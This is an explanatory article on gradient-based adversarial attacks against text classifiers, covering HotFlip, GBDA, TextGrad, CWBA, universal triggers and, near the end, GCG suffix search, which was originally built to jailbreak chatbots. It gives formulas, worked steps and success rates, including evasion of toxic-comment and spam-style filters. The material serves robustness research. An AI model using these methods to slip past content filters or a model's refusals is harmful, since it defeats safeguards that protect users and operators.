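The estimate is large when the candidate's embedding lies far from the current one in the direction of the gradient. Multiplying the embedding table by the gradient scores the whole vocabulary at once. *Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting* (2026) uses the formula to make a model's written reasoning less useful for training other models, taking the best combination of position and token at each step.

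*AllenNLP Interpret* (Wallace, Tuyls and colleagues, 2019), which presents a toolkit for explaining model predictions, includes an example of the formula applied without further rules. A positive film review ended with a recommendation to "anyone". The attack replaced that word with "inadequate", and the classifier changed its label to negative. The new sentence is ungrammatical, and it's unclear how a reader should interpret it.

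### Why the estimate is often wrong

The formula assumes that the loss keeps its current slope all the way from one token to the next. A fuller expansion of the loss adds a term for curvature:

$$J(x + \vec{v}) = J(x) + \nabla J \cdot \vec{v} + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\vec{v}^{\top} H \vec{v} + \ldots$$

The matrix $H$ contains the second derivatives. When attacking an image, halving the step halves the slope term and quarters the curvature term, so small steps make the estimate accurate. A flip in a text has a fixed size, so an attacker can't shrink it to make the estimate more accurate.

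The estimate can be far too low, as the gradients that Liang and colleagues published for "flim" show. Swapping the two letters takes two flips, and their four derivatives give an estimated rise of 0.07 in the loss for "Film". But the network's probability for "Film" fell from 99.6% to at most 1%, so the true rise was about 4.6 or more. The cross-entropy loss is almost flat when a classifier is that confident, so its slope there can't be used to predict how steeply it rises once the confidence drops.

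This error has little effect on the choice of a single flip, because the flatness shrinks all the estimates for a text by roughly the same factor. It matters more in a beam search, where HotFlip adds up estimates from texts that the classifier labels with different levels of confidence. That may be why Ebrahimi and colleagues got better results on translation when they ranked the beam by the true loss so far plus the estimate for the next edit.

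Curvature in the loss can also make the gradient rank candidate edits in the wrong order. Ebrahimi and colleagues flipped one character in every word of German sentences and found a rank correlation of 0.61 between the estimated and true increases in loss. Su, Nakov and Cardie (2024), in *Corpus Poisoning via Approximate Greedy Gradient Descent*, tested token swaps against a search model that matches queries to passages. The token ranked highest by the gradient was the best one only 9% of the time, and the top ten included the best token 58% of the time.

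A poor ranking may still be good enough for an attack, since the second-best or fifth-best flip can raise the loss nearly as much as the best. On the poster for *HotFlip*, Ebrahimi and colleagues report that the attack needs one extra character flip on average, presumably compared with a search that computes exact losses. For character-level attacks, one extra flip is a small drawback given how much computation is saved.

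Gil, Chai and colleagues (2019) offer an independent check in *White-to-Black*. They attacked a toxic-comment classifier and counted the character flips needed to change the label. About 15% of the comments were mostly repeated profanities, which need many flips, so *White-to-Black* also reports averages without those comments.

| Method | Average flips, all comments | Average flips without repeated profanities |
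|---|---|---|
| Random flips | 56.0 | 24.57 |
| HotFlip, greedy | 13.8 | 2.24 |
| HotFlip, beam of 5 | 4.6 | 2.18 |
| HotFlip, beam of 10 | 4.5 | 2.16 |
| HotFlip+ | 3.2 | 1.66 |

HotFlip+, their own variant, uses the gradient to discard unpromising flips, then runs the classifier on a larger number of the rest to measure their actual effect. On ordinary comments it needs half a flip less on average than a beam of 10, but an attack takes about 2.8 times as long. The benefit of the wider beam comes almost entirely from profanity-filled comments, where the averages imply that the greedy search needed around 80 flips and the beam of 10 around 18.

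Later attacks mostly follow HotFlip+ in using the gradient's ranking as a shortlist. *How Perturbations Propagate* (2026), a study of language models, takes the 50 tokens with the highest estimates at a position and evaluates each directly. Su and colleagues draw their shortlist from all positions in the text, since one position's fifth-ranked token is more likely to work than another's hundredth. *GASLITEing the Retrieval* (2024) improves the estimate by averaging it over several randomly altered versions of the text, so it depends less on the slope at a single point.

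### Success rates on an undefended model

*HotFlip* tested the character-level attack on AG News. The victim model, a CharCNN-LSTM, uses a convolutional layer to build a representation of each word from its characters, then passes the representations to a two-layer LSTM. The model mislabelled 8.27% of unaltered test items. The attack used a beam size of 10 and was not allowed to change one vocabulary word into another, since a change like "good" to "food" would be more likely to alter the meaning.

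In a test on a tenth of the test set, the attack succeeded more than 90% of the time at a required confidence of 0.9 while changing at most 10% of the characters. At a required confidence of 0.5, it changed an average of 4.18% of the characters, or about ten in an item of 250. Greedy search did worse, especially at high confidence. About 80% of the edits were flips, and deletions outnumbered insertions by two to one.

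With no confidence requirement, the success rate using flips alone was 98.16% on the full test set of 7,600 items. This was the baseline for a test of adversarial training. It implies an after-attack accuracy of about 1.7%, meaning the model still labelled roughly 130 items correctly.

For some items, one flip was enough to change the predicted label. An item about the centenary of Soweto went from 57% "World" to 95% "Sci/Tech" when "mood" became "mooP". Another, about British party politics, went from 75% "World" to 94% "Business" with one wrong letter in "opposition". The model's initial confidence was not very high for either item, so these examples probably make the attack look easier than it was on a typical item.

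The architecture helps explain why changing one letter can matter so much. A word-level model gives unknown words a single shared embedding, but this network computes a representation for any string of characters, which can be close to that of an unrelated word. When Ebrahimi and colleagues changed "local" to "loral", the nearest words were "moral" and "coral", and "local" was not among the nearest five.

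### The word-level test

The word-level version did far worse. Ebrahimi and colleagues attacked a convolutional sentiment classifier on SST, the film-review sentences behind SST-2. To preserve meaning, they allowed a replacement only if the two words had the same part of speech and their embeddings had a cosine similarity above 0.8. They also ruled out replacing function words such as "the" and swapping one form of a word for another. With one or two replacements, they found only 41 adversarial examples, 2% of the correctly classified sentences.

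Some of the 41 are convincing. In one negative review, the reviewer wrote that "Enigma" is a good name for such an obtuse film. Changing "good" to "terrific" flipped the label without changing the reviewer's opinion of the film. Ebrahimi and colleagues concluded that such cases were too rare to pose much of a threat to word-level models.

That conclusion holds for their rules and their two-word limit. In *Gradient-based Analysis of NLP Models is Manipulable* (2020), a word-level HotFlip attack, apparently with no similarity rule, changed 31.7% of a sentiment classifier's predictions by replacing a single token. The rules probably account for most of the gap between 2% and 31.7%, but the classifiers also differ, so the gap doesn't isolate the rules' effect. The same paper describes a classifier with deliberately misleading gradients. The attack typically wasted its first replacement on the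 first word, and then needed two replacements to change a similar share of predictions, 31.4%.

Software that offers HotFlip may not run the character-level attack behind the 98% figure. TextAttack reproduces the word-level version, with a beam of 10, at most two changed words and the 0.8 similarity threshold, so its success rate should be low. The attack that OpenAttack calls HotFlip doesn't compute a gradient, so its success rate is that of a label-only query attack. It goes through the text from left to right, tries substitutes for each word and stops at the first one that changes the label. It has no limit on the number of words changed, and failed substitutes stay in the text as it moves on.

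## Optimising over continuous stand-ins for words

HotFlip's estimates are often wrong because a gradient describes the effect of small changes, and swapping one token for another is a large change. Another family of attacks replaces the words with continuous numbers (a step called relaxation), adjusts the numbers in small steps with gradient descent, and then converts them back into text. These attacks differ mainly in how they do this conversion, because numbers that fool the classifier may turn into words that don't.

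### Moving embeddings and rounding to words

The most direct approach is to shift a word's embedding in the direction that raises the loss and then pick the nearest word. Li and colleagues tested this method alongside TextBugger.

A shifted embedding can change the label even when the nearest real word doesn't. Suppose embeddings have only two numbers, and the classifier changes its label once the first number exceeds 0.5. The original word is at (0, 0), and the only other words are at (0.4, 0.4) and (1.5, 0). A shift to (0.3, 0) achieves nothing, because the nearest word is still the original. A shift to (0.6, 0) changes the label, but the nearest word is now the one at (0.4, 0.4), which doesn't change it. The attacker has to move past about (0.88, 0) before the nearest word is the one at (1.5, 0), which does change the label. That word is also much further from the original, so it is less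 likely to be a synonym.

Real embeddings have hundreds of dimensions, and most of the space between words is empty. In *Character-level White-Box Adversarial Attacks against Transformers via Attachable Subwords Substitution*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2022) say that rounding to the nearest word introduces high bias, and that attacks which steer the shift towards existing words are unstable because words are so sparsely distributed. In *Greedy Attack and Gumbel Attack*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2018) compared six attacks and rated the success rate of only one as "Low". That attack projects a gradient step onto a dictionary word, but it also randomly chooses which words to change, so the projection may not be the only reason for its low success rate.

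T-PGD, an attack from *Bridge the Gap Between CV and NLP!* (2021), has a better method for turning perturbed embeddings back into text. It adds a small perturbation to the embeddings, which grows as it passes through the layers of a BERT model. BERT's masked-language-model head, the part that predicts hidden words, then uses the perturbed output to predict a token for each position. Unlike a search for the nearest embedding, the head takes the surrounding sentence into account. The attack repeats these steps, with an extra loss term that keeps the decoded text close to the original. T-PGD takes its gradients from a local BERT that stands in for the victim model, so its success rates are those of a transfer attack and provide little evidence about attacks with white-box access.

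### The Geometry Attack

An attacker can also use a continuous target to choose between real words, without rounding. *A Geometry-Inspired Attack for Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples* (Meng and Wattenhofer, 2020) uses the two-stage structure of many classifiers, in which an encoder turns the whole text into one vector $v$ and a small final network assigns the label from that vector. The attack uses DeepFool, an algorithm from image research, to find $b$, the nearest point to $v$ at which the label would change. The text vector then needs to move from $v$ towards $b$.

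The attack then picks the word whose removal most lowers the correct class's probability and looks up its synonyms in WordNet, a lexical database. It puts each synonym into the text and runs the encoder to get a new vector $v^m$. It keeps the synonym with the largest value of

$$z^m = (v^m - v) \cdot \frac{b - v}{\lVert b - v \rVert},$$

which is the distance that the text vector moves towards the boundary. If even the best synonym moves it the wrong way, the text stays as it was. The attack then goes on to another word.

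In one negative film review, replacing "tedious" with "wordy" moved the text vector across the classifier's decision boundary, from 2.45 units on one side to 1.89 on the other. The classifier's probability for "negative" fell from 99.4% to 40.2%.

On IMDB, the attack succeeded on 96.1% of reviews against a convolutional network and 99.1% against an LSTM. On AG News, the rates were 86.5% and 87.1%. The attack replaced about 3% of the words in the IMDB reviews and about 15% in the AG News items. Because the reviews are six times as long, both figures amount to six to eight words per text.

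Meng and colleagues later adapted the attack to BERT. Their version takes its direction from the gradient of the loss with respect to the text vector. It uses the gradient with respect to the embeddings to choose which word to replace, so it no longer has to remove every word in turn. The replacements come from a pretrained BERT, and the attack discards any whose embedding has a cosine similarity below 0.5 with the original word's. With at most 20 replacements per text, it succeeded on 86.2% of AG News items, 94.6% of Yelp reviews, 98.7% of IMDB reviews and 79.6% of DBpedia's encyclopedia entries, which fall into 14 classes.

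The Geometry Attack still changes one word at a time and never revises an earlier change. Relaxing the choice of words into continuous values lets an attacker adjust every position at once.

### GBDA's blended tokens

Guo and colleagues' attack, GBDA (Gradient-based Distributional Attack), uses a table of weights $\Theta$ with one row for each of the $n$ positions in the text and one column for each of the $V$ tokens in the vocabulary. Applying softmax to a row turns it into probabilities, and drawing one token from each row produces a text. GBDA adjusts the weights until the texts drawn this way tend to fool the classifier.

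To use gradient descent, the classifier has to accept something between two tokens. GBDA gives it a blended embedding, the average of all the token embeddings weighted by their probabilities:

$$e(\pi_i) = \sum_{j=1}^{V} (\pi_i)_j \, e(j).$$

If one token has all the probability, the blended embedding is that token's embedding. If "perfect" has 70% and "spotless" 30%, the blend lies three-tenths of the way from the embedding of "perfect" to that of "spotless". The loss has a derivative with respect to these percentages.

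A classifier may respond to a half-and-half blend in a way that it responds to neither word alone, so optimising the plain averages could end in weights that fool it only as a blend. GBDA reduces this risk by sampling, using a method called Gumbel-softmax. The method rests on a fact about random draws. If one adds a random number from the Gumbel distribution to each weight in a row and picks the token with the largest total, each token comes up exactly as often as its softmax probability says it should. Picking the largest total has no useful derivative, so Gumbel-softmax replaces it with another softmax:

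$$(\tilde{\pi}_i)_j = \frac{\exp\left((\Theta_{ij} + g_{ij})/T\right)}{\sum_{v=1}^{V} \exp\left((\Theta_{iv} + g_{iv})/T\right)}.$$

Here $g_{ij}$ is the Gumbel noise, which a program can compute as $-\ln(-\ln u)$ from a random number $u$ between 0 and 1. The temperature $T$ controls how close the result is to a single token.

Take a vocabulary of three words, "perfect", "spotless" and "flawless", with weights of 2, 1 and 0. Their probabilities are 67%, 24% and 9%. If the noise happens to be 0.1, 1.5 and −0.4, the totals are 2.1, 2.5 and −0.4, so an ordinary draw would return "spotless". Gumbel-softmax gives these blends instead:

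| Temperature | perfect | spotless | flawless |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.35 | 0.37 | 0.28 |
| 1 | 0.39 | 0.58 | 0.03 |
| 0.1 | 0.02 | 0.98 | 0.00 |

A high temperature gives a smooth gradient, but the classifier's input is then a mixture that resembles no word. Lowering the temperature enough brings the input very close to a real word, but small changes in the weights then have almost no effect unless two tokens are nearly tied, so the gradient is less informative.

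### The objective and the search

GBDA minimises the sum of three terms, averaged over random samples:

$$\mathcal{L}(\Theta) = \mathbb{E}\left[\, \ell_{\text{margin}}(e(\tilde{\pi}), y; h) + \lambda_{\text{lm}} \, \mathrm{NLL}(\tilde{\pi}) + \lambda_{\text{sim}} \left(1 - R_{\text{BERT}}(x, \tilde{\pi})\right) \right].$$

The first is the margin loss, modified to reach zero only when some other class leads the original one by $\kappa$ logits. Guo and colleagues tried values of 3, 5 and 10. With two classes, a lead of 5 means a probability of 99.3% for the wrong label. This leaves a margin in case the classifier's confidence drops when the stand-ins are converted back to real text.

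The second term penalises text to which a language model assigns low probability. The model predicts each token from the ones before it, and GBDA compares that prediction with the blend at each position. The third term penalises low similarity to the original text, as measured by BERTScore. BERTScore matches each token in the original text to the most similar token in the altered one, using embeddings that reflect context, and averages these similarities with more weight on rare tokens. The multipliers $\lambda_{\text{lm}}$ and $\lambda_{\text{sim}}$ weight the two penalties. Guo and colleagues fixed $\lambda_{\text{lm}}$ at 1 and chose $\lambda_{\text{sim}}$ from the range 20 to 200.

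All the weights start at zero except those of the original tokens, which start at 12 or 15. BERT's vocabulary has about 30,500 tokens, so a weight of 12 gives the original token a probability of 84%, and a weight of 15 gives it 99%. In a 43-token news item, a starting weight of 12 would change about seven tokens at random before any optimisation, while a weight of 15 would usually change none.

The attack then takes 100 steps with Adam, a common form of gradient descent, using ten random samples per step. Afterwards, it draws up to 100 ordinary texts from the table and stops at the first one the classifier mislabels. These repeated draws can raise the success rate a good deal. If each draw has only a 3% chance of fooling the classifier, the chance that at least one in 100 does is still 95%.

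Yang and colleagues had used the same relaxation against text classifiers three years earlier, but they trained a separate network on a whole dataset to predict which words to change and what to replace them with. Their Gumbel Attack could then alter a new text without further optimisation, whereas GBDA optimises afresh for every text. The Gumbel Attack therefore suits an attacker with many texts to alter, but Yang and colleagues rated its success rate "Medium", below that of a slower query-based search from the same paper.

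### GBDA's white-box results

Guo and colleagues attacked 1,000 test texts per task on fine-tuned versions of GPT-2, BERT and the multilingual model XLM. The success rates below are calculated from their accuracy figures by the usual conversion. Similarity is the cosine between the vectors that the Universal Sentence Encoder produces for the original and altered texts.

| Dataset | Victim model | Clean accuracy (%) | After-attack accuracy (%) | ASR (%) | Similarity |
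|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG News | GPT-2 | 94.8 | 6.6 | 93.0 | 0.90 |
| AG News | XLM | 94.4 | 5.4 | 94.3 | 0.87 |
| AG News | BERT | 95.1 | 2.5 | 97.4 | 0.82 |
| DBpedia | GPT-2 | 99.2 | 5.2 | 94.8 | 0.91 |
| DBpedia | XLM | 99.1 | 7.6 | 92.3 | 0.80 |
| DBpedia | BERT | 99.2 | 7.1 | 92.8 | 0.80 |
| Yelp | GPT-2 | 97.8 | 2.9 | 97.0 | 0.94 |
| Yelp | XLM | 96.3 | 3.4 | 96.5 | 0.93 |
| Yelp | BERT | 97.3 | 4.7 | 95.2 | 0.92 |
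| IMDB | GPT-2 | 93.8 | 7.6 | 91.9 | 0.98 |
| IMDB | XLM | 87.6 | 0.1 | 99.9 | 0.97 |
| IMDB | BERT | 93.0 | 3.0 | 96.8 | 0.92 |

On MNLI, accuracy after the attack was between 1.3% and 13.5%, and similarity ranged from 0.74 to 0.93 across the models. The film and customer reviews had the highest similarity scores, probably because they are long, so a few changed tokens make up only a small part of them.

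Guo and colleagues put no hard limit on the number of changed tokens, so $\lambda_{\text{sim}}$ takes the place of a perturbation budget. Hou and colleagues found that low values produced poor texts on AG News, so they set it to 200, and GBDA succeeded on 70.3% of items against their BERT. Liu and colleagues also ran GBDA on AG News and reduced BERT's accuracy from 95.1% to 3.5%, a success rate of 96.3%. The choice of $\lambda_{\text{sim}}$ may explain part of the gap between these results, but the victim models also differ.

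One AG News item reports that the European Commission will approve accession talks with Turkey. Without the fluency penalty, GBDA produced fragments like "Thecom Commission" and "accessrage negotiations". With the penalty, the altered text had real words in grammatical places, but Barcelona had replaced Turkey, making the report false.

GBDA chooses tokens, but a deployed classifier normally receives plain text and splits it into tokens itself, and these may differ from the ones GBDA chose. For example, GBDA might choose "jui" and "cy", which spell "juicy", but the tokenizer splits that word into "juic" and "y". Guo and colleagues found that this affected about 2% of tokens and rarely made the attack fail. They computed all their accuracies after re-tokenising the text, so the table already includes the effect. An attacker could also keep sampling until the text splits back into the tokens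 GBDA chose.

### TextGrad's separate choices

GBDA's table holds a weight for every token at every position, although most successful attacks change only a few words. TextGrad, by Hou and colleagues, reduces the size of the problem by separating the choice of where to edit from the choice of what to insert.

TextGrad first shortlists replacement words by running a masked language model once on the original sentence and taking the most likely tokens for each position. It then drops antonyms, word fragments and stop-words such as "the", and allows edits only to nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs.

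Each position $i$ then has a site variable $z_i$, which is 1 if the attack edits that position and 0 otherwise. Each candidate $j$ for that position has a replacement variable $u_{ij}$, which is 1 for the chosen candidate and 0 for the others. TextGrad relaxes both to values between 0 and 1, written with a tilde, under two conditions:

$$\sum_i \tilde{z}_i \leq k, \qquad \sum_j \tilde{u}_{ij} = 1 \text{ for every } i.$$

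The first condition keeps the expected number of edits within the budget $k$, and the second makes the replacement variables at each position behave like probabilities. Both conditions define convex sets, meaning that every point on a straight line between two permitted settings is also permitted. If a gradient step lands outside such a set, the set has exactly one nearest point to return to.

At every step, TextGrad treats the relaxed values as probabilities and draws 20 real versions of the sentence. It computes the gradient of the loss on each version and averages the results. The classifier therefore never has to read a blend, as it does in GBDA. In terms of embeddings, the input at position $i$ is $(1 - z_i)\,e_{x_i} + z_i\,e_{s_i}$, where $s_i$ is the sampled candidate, and its derivative gives

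$$\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial z_i} = (e_{s_i} - e_{x_i}) \cdot \nabla_{e_i} \ell.$$

This is the HotFlip estimate for swapping in $s_i$. TextGrad averages this estimate over many versions of the sentence and uses the average to adjust probabilities, so one bad estimate does less harm than it would in a greedy search.

### One step on a four-word sentence

Suppose the sentence is "Brilliant actors perform perfectly" and the budget is one word. The site variables are currently (0.4, 0.1, 0.2, 0.3).

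To draw a version, the attack compares each site variable with a fresh random number between 0 and 1. If the numbers are 0.25, 0.70, 0.55 and 0.80, only the first is below its site variable, so the attack edits only "Brilliant". It then draws a replacement from that word's candidates, say "Splendid", and runs the classifier forwards and backwards on "Splendid actors perform perfectly". It repeats this process for 19 more versions.

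Hou and colleagues scale the averaged gradient to length 1 and use a step size of 0.8. If the scaled gradient for the four sites is (−0.1, 0.5, 0.5, −0.7), subtracting 0.8 times each entry gives

$$(0.4,\ 0.1,\ 0.2,\ 0.3) - 0.8 \times (-0.1,\ 0.5,\ 0.5,\ -0.7) = (0.48,\ -0.30,\ -0.20,\ 0.86).$$

Two entries are now negative. Setting them to zero leaves a total of 1.34, which is over the budget of 1. The projection therefore subtracts the same number $\mu$ from every entry before setting the negative ones to zero, where $\mu$ is the value that makes the total exactly 1. Here $(0.48 - \mu) + (0.86 - \mu) = 1$, so $\mu = 0.17$ and the new site variables are (0.31, 0, 0, 0.69). The attack now favours editing "perfectly".

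The same procedure applies to the replacement variables, except that they must always sum to 1. Suppose "perfectly" has the candidates "flawlessly", "well" and "beautifully", and a step moves their values to 0.88, −0.34 and 0.30. Subtracting 0.09 from each value and setting the negative one to 0 gives 0.79, 0 and 0.21.

The most likely version in the next round is "Brilliant actors perform flawlessly", with a probability of about 38%. The attack draws each site separately, so about 21% of the time it will edit both "Brilliant" and "perfectly", which breaks the one-word limit. The condition on the site variables holds only on average, so a tester who wants a strict budget has to check the final text.

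### Fluency, restarts and the value of sampling

TextGrad's fluency term uses a masked language model to measure how much less likely each new token is than the original, and sums this over the edited positions. It scores each candidate separately, which takes little computation, but two replacements that each suit the original sentence may not fit together. GBDA's language model scores the whole altered sequence, so it can penalise such mismatches. TextGrad partly compensates by drawing 20 final versions after 20 steps and keeping, from those that fool the classifier, the one with the lowest perplexity under GPT-2.

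If all 20 fail, the attack restarts from different initial values, up to ten times. Hou and colleagues report an average of 1.6 to 1.8 restarts. Removing the restarts lowered the success rate against BERT by 2 to 6 points on five datasets. Removing the random sampling as well lowered it by another 6 to 15 points, with the largest drop on AG News, from 68.9% to 54.2%. Evaluating the gradient on real sentences therefore seems to matter more than restarting.

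### Respelling words through their pieces

GBDA and TextGrad replace tokens, but readers may overlook a misspelling more easily than a new word. HotFlip's character flips don't carry over directly to BERT, because BERT has no embeddings for the individual letters inside a word and so no gradients for them. Liu and colleagues' CWBA attack avoids this problem by swapping pieces of words to change their spelling.

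The attack ranks words by the size of their gradients, then splits the top-ranked words into at least three pieces, even if BERT would normally keep them whole. It makes the first and last pieces as long as possible and leaves them unchanged. For the middle, it uses Gumbel-softmax to blend alternatives, so that "dallas", split into "da", "ll" and "as", can become "da11as", with two 1s replacing the "ll".

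CWBA applies the margin loss to both the blend and the single most likely piece, which brings what it optimises closer to the classifier's actual input. Two penalties keep the spelling recognisable. One uses vectors that are similar for pieces that look alike, which Liu and colleagues made by rendering every piece as an image in Helvetica and running it through an image-recognition network. The other penalises changes in length. The attack starts with two words and adds more until it succeeds or reaches 15.

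Against BERT on AG News, CWBA reduced accuracy from 95.1% to 3.2%, a success rate of 96.6%. Its 0.3-point advantage over the CWBA paper's own run of GBDA is too small to mean much on 1,000 texts. The attacks differ more clearly in the size of their edits, which averaged 17.3 characters per text for CWBA and 76.3 for GBDA. This is expected, since CWBA respells words and GBDA replaces them. In one business story, CWBA's changes included "econ0my" with a zero, and the label became "Sci/Tech".

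Choosing words by gradient was essential to the attack. When words were chosen at random, BERT's accuracy was 54.2% instead of 3.2%. Dropping both spelling penalties lowered accuracy only slightly, to 2.4%, but more than doubled the number of changed characters, to 37.8.

Re-tokenisation is a bigger problem for CWBA than for GBDA, because CWBA splits words in ways that the tokeniser wouldn't. Liu and colleagues found that the tokeniser split 31.2% of the altered words into different pieces from those the attack had chosen. They attribute only 3% of attack failures to this in one sentence and 35% in another, though the first figure may be a share of all attacks and the second a share of failed ones. CWBA can produce a spelling only if the vocabulary contains the necessary piece.

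### Memory, speed and permitted edits

| Attack | What it relaxes | How it returns to text | Permitted edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| T-PGD | Embeddings | A masked language model decodes them | Token replacements |
| Geometry Attack | Nothing; uses a direction for the text vector | Tests each candidate word in the text | Word replacements, up to 20 in the BERT version |
| GBDA | Weights over the whole vocabulary | Draws up to 100 texts | Any token replacements, with penalties but no fixed limit |
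| TextGrad | Edit sites and shortlisted replacements | Draws 20 texts per attempt | Replacements of content words, up to a chosen budget |
| CWBA | Weights for the middle pieces of chosen words | Draws pieces from the optimised weights | Respellings of 2 to 15 words |

GBDA needs far more memory than TextGrad. For a 43-token news item and BERT's vocabulary, GBDA optimises about 1.3 million weights, while TextGrad would need about 2,200 variables with 50 candidates per position. For a 512-token review, GBDA's table grows to 15.6 million weights, and the ten blended samples at each step take up about 600 megabytes at 32-bit precision, not counting the memory the classifier itself uses.

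Guo and colleagues report that GBDA takes about 20 seconds per adversarial example, which they call comparable to BERT-Attack. Hou and colleagues timed the attacks side by side on SST-2 and got 11.4 seconds for GBDA, 3.7 for TextGrad and 1.7 for BERT-Attack. TextGrad also succeeded more often than GBDA on all five of their datasets. GBDA is slower than TextGrad partly because it has to run the language model and the similarity measure, forwards and backwards, at every step.

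GBDA's language model must also share the victim's vocabulary, because both take the same blend as input. Guo and colleagues trained a new one to match BERT. The released code included no equivalent for RoBERTa or ALBERT, so Hou and colleagues could not test GBDA on those models. TextGrad only needs a masked language model to suggest candidates, and BERT, RoBERTa and ALBERT each come with one.

Neither GBDA nor TextGrad can insert or delete tokens, since both start with a fixed number of positions. CWBA can lengthen or shorten a word by choosing a longer or shorter piece, but it can't add a word.

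These methods were still the standard references in March 2026, when *PivotAttack* named HotFlip, GBDA and TextGrad as its examples of white-box attacks. Other papers have reused individual parts. *Enhancing Adversarial Text Attacks on BERT Models with Projected Gradient Descent* (2024) adds gradient steps to BERT-Attack and replaces its fixed budget with one that depends on how sensitive the prediction is to each token. *Generalised Eigenvalue Geometry of Semantic Adversarial Attacks* (2026) uses GBDA's blended tokens to calculate how two models respond to small changes in a text. It leaves out the random noise because it does not draw adversarial examples from the blends.

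## Added triggers and suffixes, and the effect of model size and compute

An attacker can also leave the original text unchanged and add a few tokens before or after it, as a spammer might paste a line of nonsense at the bottom of an email. This way, the attacker doesn't have to look for synonyms. A reader would notice the extra string immediately, but a spam filter classifies the message before anyone reads it. The attacker can use the same string on every text or fit a new one to each.

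### One trigger for many texts

Wallace, Feng and colleagues (2019), in *Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP*, searched for universal triggers by minimising the average loss for a wrong label $\tilde{y}$ over a set of texts $\mathcal{T}$:

$$\min_{t_{\text{adv}}} \; \mathbb{E}_{t \sim \mathcal{T}} \left[ \mathcal{L}(\tilde{y}, f(t_{\text{adv}}; t)) \right].$$

Here $f$ is the classifier, $t_{\text{adv}}$ is the trigger and $t$ is the text that follows it. To make the classifier label positive reviews as negative, $\mathcal{T}$ contains only positive reviews and $\tilde{y}$ is "negative". Making it label negative reviews as positive requires a separate trigger.

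The search starts with a filler trigger such as "the the the". The program puts the trigger in front of a batch of reviews, runs the classifier forwards and backwards, and averages the gradient at each trigger position over the batch. It uses this average in HotFlip's estimate to rank every word in the vocabulary as a replacement. For the first position, it measures the actual loss on the batch for each of the 20 top-ranked words, keeps the best and moves on to the next position. It repeats the process with new batches until the trigger stops improving.

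Averaging across reviews favours words that push many reviews the same way over words that work in only one context. Measuring the loss for several candidates, instead of accepting the top-ranked one, greatly improved the triggers. Using beam search to keep several partial triggers made little or no difference for classifiers. Wallace and colleagues also tried moving the embeddings and rounding to the nearest word, but this took longer to converge.

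They searched for triggers on one part of each dataset and tested them on another, so the results below come from texts not used in the search. Anyone who has the finished trigger can use it without access to the model.

### Effects on sentiment and inference classifiers

The first target was an LSTM trained on SST film-review sentences. Wallace and colleagues banned sentiment words from the trigger, since putting "amazing" in front of a negative review would prove little. The search returned "zoning tapping fiennes", which reduced accuracy on positive reviews from 86.2% to 29.1%. The attack success rate was therefore at least 66%, and higher if the trigger also corrected some of the model's earlier mistakes. On negative reviews, "comedy comedy blutarsky" reduced accuracy from 86.6% to 23.6%, a success rate of at least 73%.

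Longer triggers lowered accuracy more. A one-word trigger lowered accuracy on positive reviews to 46%, and a ten-word trigger lowered it to 13%. For a second sentiment model, which built its word representations from characters, the four-character trigger "u^{b" lowered accuracy from 89.1% to 51.5%.

A small project by Arockiaraj, Feng and colleagues (2026), *Universal Adversarial Triggers*, illustrates why the ban on sentiment words matters. They ran the same search, apparently without the ban, and found the trigger "sucks lifeless lifeless", which cut accuracy on positive reviews from 91.0% to 8.6%. Sampling words at random and keeping the most damaging combination produced "pointless sooooo lifeless", which cut accuracy to 11.3%, so using the gradient lowered accuracy by less than three additional points. A third method, which moved the embeddings and then rounded them to the nearest words,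 cut accuracy only to 68.0%.

Arockiaraj and colleagues mainly wanted triggers that read like real phrases, which *Universal Adversarial Attacks with Natural Triggers for Text Classification* (2020) had also aimed for. They allowed only common sequences of parts of speech and penalised high perplexity. One resulting trigger was "irredeemably disgusting garbage", and accuracy fell as low as 4%. The phrase is fluent, but it also harshly criticises the film, so many of the flipped predictions are hardly errors.

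The most extreme results came from SNLI, an inference dataset with the same three labels as MNLI. Each example pairs a premise with a hypothesis. Wallace and colleagues added one word to the front of the hypothesis, which they found using the averaged gradients of two models, ESIM and DA. They then tested transfer on a third model, DA-ELMo, which they had left out of the search. The table gives accuracy in percent.

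| Correct label | Added word | ESIM | DA | DA-ELMo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entailment | none | 89.49 | 89.46 | 90.88 |
| Entailment | nobody | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.50 |
| Entailment | championship | 0.83 | 0.06 | 0.77 |
| Neutral | none | 84.62 | 79.71 | 83.04 |
| Neutral | nobody | 0.53 | 8.45 | 13.61 |
| Neutral | sleeping | 6.06 | 15.84 | 28.86 |
| Contradiction | none | 86.31 | 84.80 | 85.17 |
| Contradiction | joyously | 73.31 | 70.93 | 60.67 |

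With "nobody" added to the front of the hypothesis, DA labelled 99.43% of the entailment pairs as contradictions. Some of these answers are arguably right, because "nobody" can negate the hypothesis. Adding "championship" instead moved 98.40% of the same pairs to "neutral". That word doesn't negate the hypothesis, though it may leave a strict reader unsure what the hypothesis claims.

The dataset itself explains much of this. Wallace and colleagues ranked the words in SNLI hypotheses by pointwise mutual information, which compares how often a word occurs with a label to how often it would if the two were unrelated:

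$$\mathrm{PMI}(\text{word}, \text{class}) = \log \frac{p(\text{word}, \text{class})}{p(\text{word})\, p(\text{class})}.$$

"Nobody" ranked highest for contradictions. Three other high-ranking words, "no", "tv" and "naked", cut DA's accuracy on entailment pairs to between 1% and 4%. Someone with the training data could have found these triggers by counting words, without computing gradients. The shared dataset probably also explains why the triggers worked so well on DA-ELMo.

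Contradictions were much harder to flip. Wallace and colleagues suspect that the models predict entailment when the two sentences share many words. A fixed trigger can't increase the overlap with an unseen premise.

Universal strings still work on some recent systems. *FlipJev* (2026), a query-only attack, found one suffix for each of 12 datasets. On about 30 held-out inputs per dataset, these suffixes flipped 3% to 67% of the decisions the model had first made correctly and confidently.

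### Greedy coordinate gradient

Greedy coordinate gradient (GCG) can fit a separate string to each text. Zou and colleagues introduced it in 2023 to get chatbots to answer harmful requests, and Howe and colleagues adapted it to classifiers. They gave each classifier a short instruction, the text and the word "Answer:", and the attack inserted ten tokens just before that word.

The ten tokens start out arbitrary. In each iteration, a backward pass gives HotFlip's estimate for every possible token at each of the ten positions, and the attack keeps the 256 best tokens per position. The attack then draws 128 of the 2,560 possible swaps at random, runs the classifier on each resulting text, and keeps the text with the lowest loss for the wrong label. The next iteration starts from that text with a new gradient.

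The swap that the gradient ranks highest is often not the best one, so GCG, like HotFlip+, uses the gradient only to discard poor swaps and then chooses among the rest based on the classifier's actual output.

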